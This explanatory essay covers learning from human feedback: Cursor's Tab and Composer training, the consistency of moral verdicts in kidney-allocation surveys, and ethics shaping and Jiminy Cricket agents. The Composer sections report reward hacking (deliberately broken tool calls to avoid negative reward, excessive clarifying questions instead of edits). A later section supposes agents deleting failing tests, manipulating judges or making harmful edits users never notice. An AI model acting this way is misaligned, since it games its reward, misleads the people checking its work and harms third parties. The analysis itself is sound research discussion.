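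### What the results show

According to Cursor, the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If programmers used to accept 25 out of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and accept about 25, so they would reject 54 instead of 75. The new model seems to have dropped mostly suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

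These are the company's own figures, and it published no acceptance rates, sample sizes or margins of error. It also compared two complete models, so it isn't clear how much of the gain was due to learning from verdicts.

GitHub got similar results with a different method. To train its "next edit suggestions", it had a large reasoning model grade the suggestions instead of using programmers' responses. In A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time, the November 2025 release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions, with a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. Its successor also relies on a grader, according to Visual Studio Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026). The two companies started from different models, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Tab is evidence that learning directly from verdicts works on a large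 scale, but not that it works better than learning from a trained judge.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of whether a suggestion was useful. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub admits that its early focus on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. Some programmers probably press the Tab key by reflex and delete the result later. If they did so for 5% of the suggestions they don't want, the formula for unequal flip rates would put Tab's real threshold at 21% instead of 25%.

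### From single suggestions to an agent

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to written requests. Its users don't press a key to accept or reject each step, so Cursor has to infer whether they approved from what they do next.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases it. The researchers found the reward signal noisy even with on-policy data, and needed large batches to see any progress.

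An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The improvements in the first two measures are small, and Cursor again gives no margins of error. User feedback is also only part of Composer's training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the next version with large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks.

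Composer less clearly learns without a model of users' verdicts than Tab does. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a language model that reads users' replies and judges whether the users are satisfied. Cursor uses it to compare versions of the agent. If these judgements also feed into the training reward, Composer has the loosest arrangement, in which a helper model labels the data.

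### Broken tool calls

Composer found two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

As a made-up example, suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the average reward across all tasks, used as the baseline, is 0.3. If Composer completes a hard task only 20% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. This is 0.9 below the baseline, so the policy gradient makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely.

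Suppose Composer sometimes breaks a call by accident. Cursor discards the example, so it causes no update. A reward equal to the baseline of 0.3 would also cause no update, so discarding a broken call has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0.3, which is far better than −0.6. Because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, broken calls become more likely as honest attempts become less likely.

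Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. The reward for a broken call must be no higher than the average reward for an honest attempt at the hardest tasks. If a broken call received −0.5, it would still score better than an honest attempt that received −0.6.

### Questions instead of edits

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but Jackson and colleagues found that a quirk in the reward function meant "the incentive never reverses", and the share of responses with edits fell steeply.

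They don't describe the quirk, but one simple possibility is that this part of the reward penalized unwanted edits and gave nothing for good ones. The table compares such a reward with one like Tab's. Both subtract 0.25 for an unwanted edit and give 0 for a question.

| Chance that the user wants the edit | Edit, penalties only | Edit, with 0.75 for wanted edits | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0 |
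| 60% | −0.10 | +0.35 | 0 |
| 95% | −0.01 | +0.70 | 0 |

With a reward for wanted edits, asking is better for the riskiest request and editing for the other two. If there are only penalties, asking is always better, even when the request is almost perfectly clear. Setting b to 0 in the threshold formula c / (b + c) gives a threshold of 1, so the agent should edit only if it is certain.

Rewarding wanted edits may still not be enough if the agent can ask before editing. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the user wants the edit, and that a question would remove all doubt. Editing at once has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.65. Asking first and then making the right edit gives the full 0.75. If questions carry no penalty, the agent should therefore ask whenever it is less than certain, which users would soon find maddening.

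The designers can fix this by adding a penalty for interrupting with a question. If they subtract 0.15, asking first is worth 0.60, and the agent does better to edit at once whenever the chance is above 85%. A reward of 0 for doing nothing is right only if doing nothing has no downside for anyone, or if the designers have accounted for that downside elsewhere, as the helpline's designers did in b.

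Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward function, though it doesn't say how. It might easily have missed the problem if it had watched only the quality of edits. For example, Heule and Katz measure a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the code after fixed periods. An agent that avoids risky edits would raise its Keep Rate while doing less of the work.

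If the correction were too strong, the agent would have the opposite fault and change code when the user only wanted an answer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* includes a test for this "eager editing".

Inaction can have causes other than the reward. An early version of GitHub's next edit suggestions learned by imitation but still often did nothing. GitHub blamed the training data, which came from pull requests (finished changes that programmers submit for review) and didn't show how people edit unfinished code.

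### Whether real users make hacks easier to catch

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training an agent on a live product increases the risk of reward hacking, because the agent can exploit any flaw in how the company collects data and computes rewards. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be caught than in a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

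This argument has some merit. Real users may raise complaints that a simulated user would not, because its designers did not think of them. Cursor can also release a correction within hours.

However, neither of Cursor's examples shows users' verdicts correcting the agent. Users who ran into broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance could not affect the training. Users also provided the evidence of the problem with clarifying questions, but Cursor's staff had to find it by tracking how often Composer edited code, which the reward did not measure.

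Developers can do this in a simulation too, so monitoring probably matters more than whether the users are real. While training Composer 2 on simulated tasks, Cursor's researchers noticed that the model had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. They added rewards to discourage these habits. GitHub's model similarly wrote too many comments because its reward favoured longer suggestions.

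Jackson and colleagues also say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. This is true by definition, but rewards often don't capture what users want, which is why reward hacking is a problem.

### Harm that the user doesn't report

The argument is strongest when a programmer gets a bad edit, notices it soon and has to deal with the consequences. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Many moral harms take longer to appear, stay hidden from the user or fall on someone else.

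The agent might store customers' passwords insecurely in a program that otherwise works. The user is satisfied and the training rewards the edit. If thieves steal the passwords two years later, Cursor could have made about 3,500 more updates by then at its present pace. Cursor expects future agents to work on longer tasks, where users will give feedback less often but will judge a complete result. That feedback would help with problems that appear within hours or days, but not with a theft two years later.

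An agent can also hide problems from the person judging its work. It might delete a test that its code fails, so that the user, who would have objected to the deletion, sees only passing tests and approves. Experiments with chatbots trained on simulated user approval have shown that agents can even manipulate the person judging them.

The hardest case is harm to other people. If the user asks for a subscription page and the agent makes subscriptions very difficult to cancel, the user may be happy with the extra income, but the customers have no way to reject the edit. The user's verdict correctly records what the user wants, so neither more verdicts nor more careful users would help.

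An assistant's failure to act is especially likely to go unreported when it harms someone other than the user. A programmer who gets a question instead of an edit can complain, but a helpline caller may never know that the assistant could have raised an alert.

For the same reason, designers cannot always leave the threshold to the user. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) reports that some programmers wanted fewer suggestions and others more, so no single default could suit everyone. Copilot now offers low, medium and high settings. This is sensible for a code editor, because the person who chooses the setting is also the one interrupted. But on a helpline, a responder might choose "low" to get a quieter shift, and that choice would also affect the callers.

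## Kidney allocation surveys: how steady moral verdicts are

The helpline example assumed that each reviewer has a considered verdict and sometimes records the opposite one. To check this, researchers have to ask the same person the same moral question several times, but they almost never do so in surveys for training AI systems. The few studies that have done it mostly use the question of which of two patients should get a single donor kidney. Software already helps to match kidneys with patients, and some researchers want to train it on people's moral judgements.

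### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another. Participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks, and in each session they made 60 choices between two invented patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognize. Many participants dropped out, so the results come from the 19 and 52 people, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers.

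Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy, and participants gave their own usual answer to these about 99% of the time. In one of the three harder pairs, patient A would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependants and had waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependant and had waited seven years. B could work longer hours after the transplant but was overweight. Participants chose A 63% of the time, and on average they departed from their own usual answer 14% of the time. For the four pairs that most divided people, the average was 10–14%, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%.

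People differed widely in how consistent they were, which the averages don't show. On each hard pair in the second study, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four split their answers almost evenly between the two options. Only five of the 52 people were fully consistent on all six pairs.

In a later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, again with 60 choices in each. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. They ranged from the easiest, where one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, to the hardest, where the eight features were split four against four. People departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often on the harder pairs.

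These figures may be too low for the general public. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but didn't complete three sessions, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious.

### Converting changed answers into a flip rate

If a person's answers flip at random with rate e, two answers to the same question will disagree when exactly one is flipped, which has probability 2e(1 − e). An 18% disagreement rate therefore implies a flip rate of 10%.

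The kidney studies measure the share of answers that differ from a person's most common answer, which is a direct estimate of e. If 18% of answers differ from the most common one, two answers picked at random will disagree about 30% of the time.

The conversion does apply to *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), which asked 288 people about six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone could cause one death to prevent several others. Participants rated each act from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and rated it again about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% of them (14% on average) crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Verdicts were steadiest for a dilemma in which a surgeon could kill a patient for his organs, and least steady for one in which a switch would divert poisonous gas towards one worker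 instead of five.

In a non-moral task reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

| Study | Measure | Result | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, pairs that divided people | Departures from usual answer | 10–14% | 10–14% |
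| Keswani and colleagues | Departures from usual answer | 6–20% | 6–20% |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Disagreement between two answers | 8–20% | 4–11% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Disagreement between two answers | 32% | 20% |

On these figures, moral verdicts are at least as steady as people's preferences between chatbot replies, though the chatbot figure comes from only ten people. Even if each answer flips independently 20% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong only 6% of the time.

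Both measures can understate the problem. A participant who answers six times by tossing a coin will depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time on average, because the usual answer is whichever came up more often. The conversion formula can mislead when some people are steadier than others. If a fifth of people answer at random and everyone else is perfectly steady, two answers from the same person will disagree 10% of the time on average. The formula converts this to a flip rate of about 5%, but the actual rate is 50% for those answering at random and 0% for everyone else.

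### Flips are more common on hard cases

The helpline correction used one flip rate for every conversation. A single rate is clearly wrong for moral choices, because people almost never flip on easy pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answered inconsistently. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. On one hard pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

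Keswani and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then used those weights to score the patients. Participants changed their answers more when the two patients' scores were close. This held when the researchers estimated the weights only from pairs that were not repeated, so the result isn't just an effect of using the same answers twice. The number of differences between the patients wasn't decisive. One pair differed on all five features and still got the same answer 99% of the time, because nearly everyone thought one patient had the stronger claim.

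Missing information may also make verdicts less steady. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney decisions, using two of the hard pairs from the earlier study. Some wanted to know more about the patients before making a firm choice. Someone who imagines a patient's children as young on Monday and grown up on Thursday may reach different verdicts by the same reasoning.

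Using a single flip rate to correct every pair overcorrects easy pairs and undercorrects hard ones. Across all six repeated pairs in the second study, people flipped, or departed from their usual answer, about 7% of the time. If a designer applies that rate to an easy pair on which someone chooses A 99% of the time, the corrected share is (0.99 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.14), or 107%, which is impossible. For a hard pair on which they choose A 86% of the time, the corrected share is 92%, which leaves more than half of the flips uncorrected.

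The Bradley–Terry formula handles this better because it already allows for people changing their answers more often on close calls. But the learner still needs more answers to hard questions than to easy ones, and it can't skip the hard ones, because a choice in which one patient is better in every respect doesn't show how someone weighs waiting time against years of life.

Flip rates may also differ between people on opposite sides of a question, which can make a minority preference look like the majority's. On one of the hard pairs, 53% of choices went to patient A. If everyone flips equally often, most people prefer A. But if those who prefer A flip 7% of the time and those who prefer B flip 19% of the time, the same 53% would arise with only 46% preferring A. The average instability would also be almost exactly what the researchers observed.

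There is some evidence of such one-sided errors in data for language models. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistency in two collections of human ratings was biased in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. This change may partly reflect different values among the removed annotators rather than error.

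### People without a settled answer

The correction also assumes that there is a right answer, which a flip reverses. Someone who chooses A 55% of the time may have no preference. Treating the other 45% of their answers as flips means dividing by 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1, which makes sampling error ten times larger.

Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. These preferences carry some information, but changing the wording or order of the questions might have changed them.

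Boerstler and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation. A person may consistently believe that two patients have equal claims and pick one because the survey requires it, so their answers can vary while their view stays the same. However, the researchers point out that the patients still care who is chosen. In such cases, a designer might reasonably prefer a lottery or a human decision to a rule that turns a 55% tendency to choose patient A into a certainty.

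### Whether the decision rule itself drifts

To see whether people were changing how they decide, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's choices in each session. They then used the models to choose between the patients in 10,000 random pairs and measured how often two models of the same person agreed, after allowing for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions increased, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

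Models fitted to only 60 answers would differ somewhat even if the person had not changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating participants who applied a fixed set of rules without error. In their second study, models from different sessions agreed 89% of the time for the simulated participants and 80% for the real ones. More than half of the disagreement for real people may therefore come from the limited data. The rest could come from changes in their rules or random flips in their answers.

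They also found that two sessions from the same person agreed only about 6 percentage points more than two different people did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so contained more error.

Keswani and colleagues then divided participants by how steady their answers and their fitted models were. They describe three patterns:

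- People with steady answers tended to simplify. Over the sessions, they relied more on whichever feature mattered most to them.
- Some people changed their answers although their fitted models stayed much the same. They weighed many features throughout, which may have led to more close calls.
- People whose answers and models were both unsteady also used many features, but the weights on those features moved a good deal between sessions.

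The third pattern is hard to interpret. The researchers measured movement by adding up all the changes in a person's fitted weights so far. That total can only rise, and random answers would also raise it by making the weights fluctuate. The researchers say these participants may have been answering more randomly, or treating each case on its own without trying to be consistent.

### What happens to a model trained on these answers

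The same study trained three kinds of model to predict people's choices. The first is a small neural network that scores each patient, trained with the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers describe it as an adaptation of DPO, although it works much like a small reward model. The second is a network that predicts the choice directly from the features. They trained both networks separately for each person, on 80% of that person's answers, and tested them on the rest. The third is GPT-2, an early language model, trained on half of everyone's pooled answers.

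The first model made 16 percentage points more errors for people with unsteady answers and unsteady fitted models than for people who were steady in both. The second showed a similar gap. GPT-2 had a gap of only 5 points, but it made worse predictions for every group than the individual models did.

A higher error rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned the person's values less well, because the test answers contain flips too. Suppose a model mispredicts 10% of a person's considered answers. If 5% of the recorded answers are flipped, its error rate will appear to be 14%. If 20% are flipped, it will appear to be 26%, although the model predicts the considered answers just as well. Flipped test answers probably explain some of the gap between steady and unsteady people.

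A second test gives better evidence of drift. The researchers trained the first model on one session and tested it on later ones. In three of four comparisons, its error rate for the least steady group rose with the number of choices since training. A constant flip rate would not cause this rise, but participants might have caused it by growing tired and answering more carelessly in later sessions.

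If the drift is real, a correction for random flips would blend people's old and new rules. Methods that give more weight to recent answers would pick up the new rules, but also the effects of fatigue. Keswani and colleagues note that the right method depends on why people's answers changed, which can't be determined from their choices alone.

### Slips and changes of mind

Two people might each answer the same question ten times. One chooses A five times and then B five times, while the other switches back and forth with no pattern. Both depart from their usual answer half the time, but the first may have changed their mind and the second probably has no firm view. A single measure of instability doesn't capture the order of the answers, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

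Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third round. The odds of another reversal were about five times as high for people who had reversed between the first two rounds as for the others. If every reversal were an independent slip, the odds would be about eleven times as high, because about half of the people who had reversed would do so again, compared with about 8% of the others. If every reversal were a lasting change of mind, the odds would be no higher. Most changes therefore seem not to have lasted, although the comparison is rough and some may have.

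Only about 16% of people reported changing their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for only 19% of the reversals. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflection were also weak predictors of who would change. People don't always know why they changed an answer, so these results don't rule out reasoning as a cause.

Reasoned changes were easier to find in the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, where 4 of the 20 participants changed an opinion while explaining it. One had said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. This participant had noticed something relevant that they had missed before, so it would be a mistake to treat the change as a flip and correct it.

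### Hypothetical patients and real outcomes

These verdicts are all stated choices about invented cases, mostly made by members of the public with no experience of transplants. The participants never saw an outcome, whereas the helpline reviewer gives outcome feedback on whether a caller needed help. That is probably an easier question than which of two patients should get a kidney, so the flip rates in the table may be higher than the reviewer's.

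Seeing outcomes can also change people's moral views. In *Metacognitive Learning from Consequences of Past Choices Shapes Moral Decision-Making* (2024), 387 people faced a series of realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule conflicted with a weighing of costs and benefits. They saw the consequences after each choice, which influenced their later decisions. Outcome feedback might therefore reduce mistakes but make people's moral views shift more over time.

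### Which verdict should the agent follow?

When someone's view changes, the designers must decide which version the agent should learn. They could use the earlier view, the later one, an average of the two, or the view the person would hold on reflection.

People's earlier answers may be more careful than their later ones. Those who simplified their decisions over several sessions could have been tired, and few designers would want to train an agent on the shortcuts people take to finish a survey. But people may also simplify because they have worked out what matters to them, in which case their later answers are a better guide. A person can also reasonably object to an agent that holds them to a view they have given up.

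Averaging a person's answers makes sense when they vary because of random slips, but it is harder to defend when the person has changed their mind. Suppose someone used to give kidneys to whoever had waited longest and now gives them to whoever would gain the most years of life. An average of the two rules might favour a patient who comes second on both counts. This could be a sensible compromise, but the person has never held that policy.

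The reflective view is the best one to use in principle, since a person who has considered the relevant reasons is less likely to regret the verdict, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Asking people for their principles isn't enough, because what they say may not match how they choose. In the extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?*, the participants with the steadiest answers said they relied on more features than their choices suggested.

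People become more consistent when they see similar cases together than when they see them separately. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged pairs of morally equivalent cases and then judged them again. An overall measure of inconsistency fell by 23% when the cases appeared separately the second time and by 38% when they appeared side by side. It fell by 48% when people saw their earlier answers and were asked whether these were consistent, but the extra reduction could have been due to chance. About 30% of the original inconsistencies did not change.

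Greater consistency is not always an improvement, because a person can make two judgements match by changing the better one. The designers also influence the result when they decide which cases count as alike. Even so, asking people to briefly review their conflicting verdicts seems worthwhile for decisions this serious, especially if they also give a reason. The designers could then keep changes that people gave reasons for, average out slips, and leave persistent ties to a human.

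People may need someone else to point out conflicts between their own moral verdicts. In two experiments, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that people notice inconsistency more readily in other people's judgements than in their own (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*). A survey designer might therefore get more thoughtful answers by presenting participants' earlier verdicts to them as a stranger's, though this would involve a small deception.

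## Grid worlds and text games: ethical corrections to a task-trained agent

The kidney surveys collected only moral choices. An agent usually also has a task, such as fetching an object or finishing a game, for which its designers can write an ordinary reward. Some methods learn from human verdicts without a task reward, while others keep the task reward and use human judgement only to correct how the agent does the task.

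Correcting an agent that already knows its task saves people from teaching it the whole task by approval and disapproval. But the correction is then weighed against the task reward, so the designers must decide how many points to deduct for a moral lapse.

### Ethics shaping

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) proposed an early method of this kind, which needs only records of what people did, not verdicts. Wu and Lin assume that most human conduct is ethical whatever its purpose, so the people recorded may have been jogging or wandering about rather than doing the agent's task. On this assumption, a robot should walk around a sleeping baby if nearly all people do.

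The method estimates a human policy μ(a | s) from the records and compares it with the agent's own policy π(a | s). It then adds a correction H to the task reward:

H = −k₁ × D, if π(a | s) > μ(a | s) and μ(a | s) < t₁

H = +k₂ × D, if π(a | s) < μ(a | s) and μ(a | s) > t₂

H = 0 otherwise

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in that state, the same measure used to keep a language model near its reference policy. The threshold t₁ is close to 0, so the agent receives a penalty only for actions that people almost never take, and t₂ is high, so it receives a bonus only for actions that people strongly prefer. Between the thresholds no correction applies, so the agent can differ from people, for example by taking a shorter route.

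The scale weights k₁ and k₂ determine how much ethics counts relative to the task. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and can save two steps by walking over a sleeping baby, which the human policy does with a probability of 2%. If the robot is equally likely to walk over the baby or go around, D is 1.27. Ignoring discounting, the penalty exceeds the 2 points saved only if k₁ is above 2 / 1.27 ≈ 1.6. With a lower k₁, the robot learns to walk over the baby. The penalty also shrinks as the robot improves, since D is only 0.02 once the robot's probability of walking over the baby has dropped to 5%.

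Wu and Lin tuned both weights and reported the best results. Tuning them this way requires a separate measure of ethical behaviour, which the human records were supposed to make unnecessary.

The learner is SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Its update uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes in the next state, even if that action is a random exploratory one, whereas Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in that state. A SARSA robot tends to keep further away from a sleeping baby because its Q-values reflect the risk of an occasional random move.

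### From labels to probabilities

Wu and Lin estimated the human policy with a rule from *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013). The rule was meant for a trainer who watches an agent and labels its actions "right" or "wrong". The confidence parameter C is the probability that a label is correct, so it equals 1 minus the flip rate.

A correct action gets the label "right" with probability C, and an incorrect one gets it with probability 1 − C. Each "right" therefore multiplies the odds that the action is correct by C / (1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same amount. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, then

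P(action is correct) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has exactly one correct action, so labels on the alternatives count as well:

μ(a | s) is proportional to C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Suppose one of two actions has three net approvals and the other has no labels. At C = 0.8, each approval multiplies the odds in favor of the first action by 4, which makes them 64 to 1, or 98%. At C = 0.6, each approval multiplies them by only 1.5, which gives 3.4 to 1, or 77%.

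The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those of its task policy and rescales the products to add up to 1. It relies more on its own experience when the trainer is less reliable. For example, if the task policy gives the approved action a 20% chance, the combined chance is 94% at C = 0.8 but 46% at C = 0.6.

Griffith and colleagues tested the rule on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer. They scored each method on a scale where 0 matches a learner without labels and 1 is the maximum. When every action in Pac-Man got a correct label, the rule scored 0.77 and converting the labels into rewards scored 0.54. When only 55% of labels were correct, the rule did about as well as learning without labels (−0.01), while converting them into rewards did much worse (−0.47). Another method, which adds a hand-tuned bonus when the agent chooses an action,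 did better than the rule in one of the noisier Pac-Man tests.

The researchers also tried wrong values of C when the true value was 0.8. Assuming 0.55 made the labels almost useless. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games. They recommend overestimating C slightly, but warn that overestimating can also lead to a worse policy.

A slight overestimate of C is riskier with moral verdicts, because the rule uses only the difference between the two counts. Suppose people call an action right 55 times and wrong 45 times. At C = 0.8, the net count of 10 gives odds of more than a million to one that the action is right. But labels that are 80% reliable would almost never split 55 to 45, so the split suggests that people have no settled view, as with the hardest kidney pairs.

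*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that later researchers validated the rule with human trainers. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the rule to handle crowds of trainers.

### Milk, babies and simulated people

In Wu and Lin's main experiment, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 grid to fetch milk from the opposite corner. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. When the robot moves onto a baby's square, it comforts a crying baby but hurts any other. The task reward is 20 points for reaching the milk and −1 for any other step, regardless of the effect on the babies.

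With ethics shaping, the robot crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it took about as long to learn the task as it did without shaping. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people whose behaviour it learned from, because they reacted only to babies on neighbouring squares, while the robot could learn a route that passed several.

Wu and Lin also tested two driving tasks, with a reward of −20 for a collision and 0.5 for driving straight. In one, the car learned to avoid injured cats with no significant change in collisions or task reward. In the other, elderly people were stranded in traffic, and the car had to drive through their positions to pick them up. It rescued many more of them and had about as many collisions, but its task reward was slightly lower.

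The "human" data in all three experiments were synthetic. For the milk task, Wu and Lin generated random walks that followed the two rules about babies 95% of the time, and they set C to 0.95. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a rule the designers put into nearly noise-free data, but not that real human conduct contains such a rule. In the cat experiment, the simulated drivers put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions, which few passengers would want.

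In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) object that learning from observed behaviour aligns an agent with human habits, which may not be ethical. If nine in ten drivers exceed the speed limit on a road, ethics shaping could penalize a car for obeying it. Wu and Lin's answer is to collect data from people with many different goals. This helps with habits tied to one goal, such as rushing to catch a train, but not with speeding, which people do on all sorts of trips.

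The method also has trouble with choices that have no moral content. Wu and Lin count each recorded action as one "right" label, so at C = 0.95 each extra observation multiplies the odds by 19. Suppose six of ten people pass a table on the left and four on the right, for no particular reason. The rule gives passing on the right a probability of about 0.3%, which could easily fall below t₁ and bring a penalty. With 100 people and a split of 52 to 48, the odds against the less common choice would be about 130,000 to 1. Using the share of people who made that choice would instead give 40% in the first case and 48% in the second, both well away from either threshold.

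This problem did little visible damage in the milk experiment, perhaps because there are 48,620 equally short routes and the weights were tuned. The method has the opposite problem in a rare emergency. Without records, it assigns each of the four actions a probability of 25%, which probably lies between the thresholds, so the agent gets no ethical guidance.

### Jiminy Cricket

Text adventure games offer far more varied situations than a grid world. The player reads a description, types a command such as "open the door", and earns points for progress. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled morally relevant events throughout the source code of 25 commercial games, mostly from the 1980s, which runs to more than 400,000 lines. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is from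 1 to 3, with murder rated 3 and theft rated 2.

The games' own scores are a poor guide to conduct. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The basic agent uses a language model to suggest commands and Q-learning to choose among them. To correct it, the researchers took another language model and trained it to predict people's moral judgements of short scenarios. This scorer rates each command, and if the rating m(a) passes a threshold, the agent subtracts 10 from the Q-value:

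Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10, if m(a) > 0.39

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise

The agent chooses each command with probability proportional to e^Q′, so the subtraction makes a flagged command about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others, which effectively bans it.

The table compares several versions of the agent. Immorality is the total seriousness of the agent's harmful acts towards others in an episode of up to 100 commands. The perfect scorer uses the labels in the source code, which the other agents never have access to.

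| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Scorer, subtracts 10 past the threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Scorer, penalty in proportion to the rating | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Scorer, −0.5 in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Perfect scorer, −0.5 in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Perfect scorer, subtracts 10 | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

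The thresholded correction reduced immorality by 39% while barely lowering the game score. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives a 64% reduction.) Two of the 25 games accounted for about half of the improvement. The perfect scorer removed nearly all immoral acts, so the learned scorer's mistakes caused most of those that remained under it.

The threshold helped because the ratings contain errors. With a proportional penalty, a harmless command with a rating of 0.2 loses 2 points, which makes it about seven times less likely. With the threshold, a rating that low carries no penalty.

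Subtracting the penalty from the Q-value worked better than adding it to the reward, but the comparison is uneven because the Q-value penalty was 10 and the reward penalty was only 0.5. The Q-value penalty also blocks a harmful act immediately, while the reward penalty works only after the agent has tried the act.

### What a flag is worth

The researchers set the threshold so that the scorer flagged 10% of the harmless commands in a test set. At that rate, if one suggested command in twenty were immoral, the scorer would flag about twice as many harmless commands as immoral ones, even if it caught every immoral one.

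Griffith and colleagues' rule can help judge the size of the penalty. If the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q, multiplying those probabilities by the label probabilities is the same as adding Δ × ln(C / (1 − C)) to each Q-value. Each net disapproval then subtracts 1.39 from an action's Q-value at C = 0.8 and 0.41 at C = 0.6. A flag with a 10% false alarm rate can change the odds by a factor of 10 at most, which is the same as subtracting 2.3 from the Q-value.

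The evidence alone therefore justifies at most 2.3 of the 10 points. The rest has to come from a judgement that committing a wrong is much worse than missing a harmless command. That judgement may well be right, but it is the same kind of choice as b and c on the helpline, and the designers should make it openly.

The many false alarms hardly lowered the game scores, probably because the agents completed less than 4% of a game and had many other commands to try. A more capable agent would more often reach points where a flagged command is the only way forward.

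The scorer also makes mistakes because it rates only the word "I" followed by the command, without the surrounding story. "I take the lamp" describes theft in someone's house but not in an abandoned cellar. In *Ethics in Action*, Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) also object that fixed scores for single actions ignore the moral value of what comes later. They instead add a moral constraint to the training objective, so the agent can learn to trade off game performance against immoral behaviour over time.

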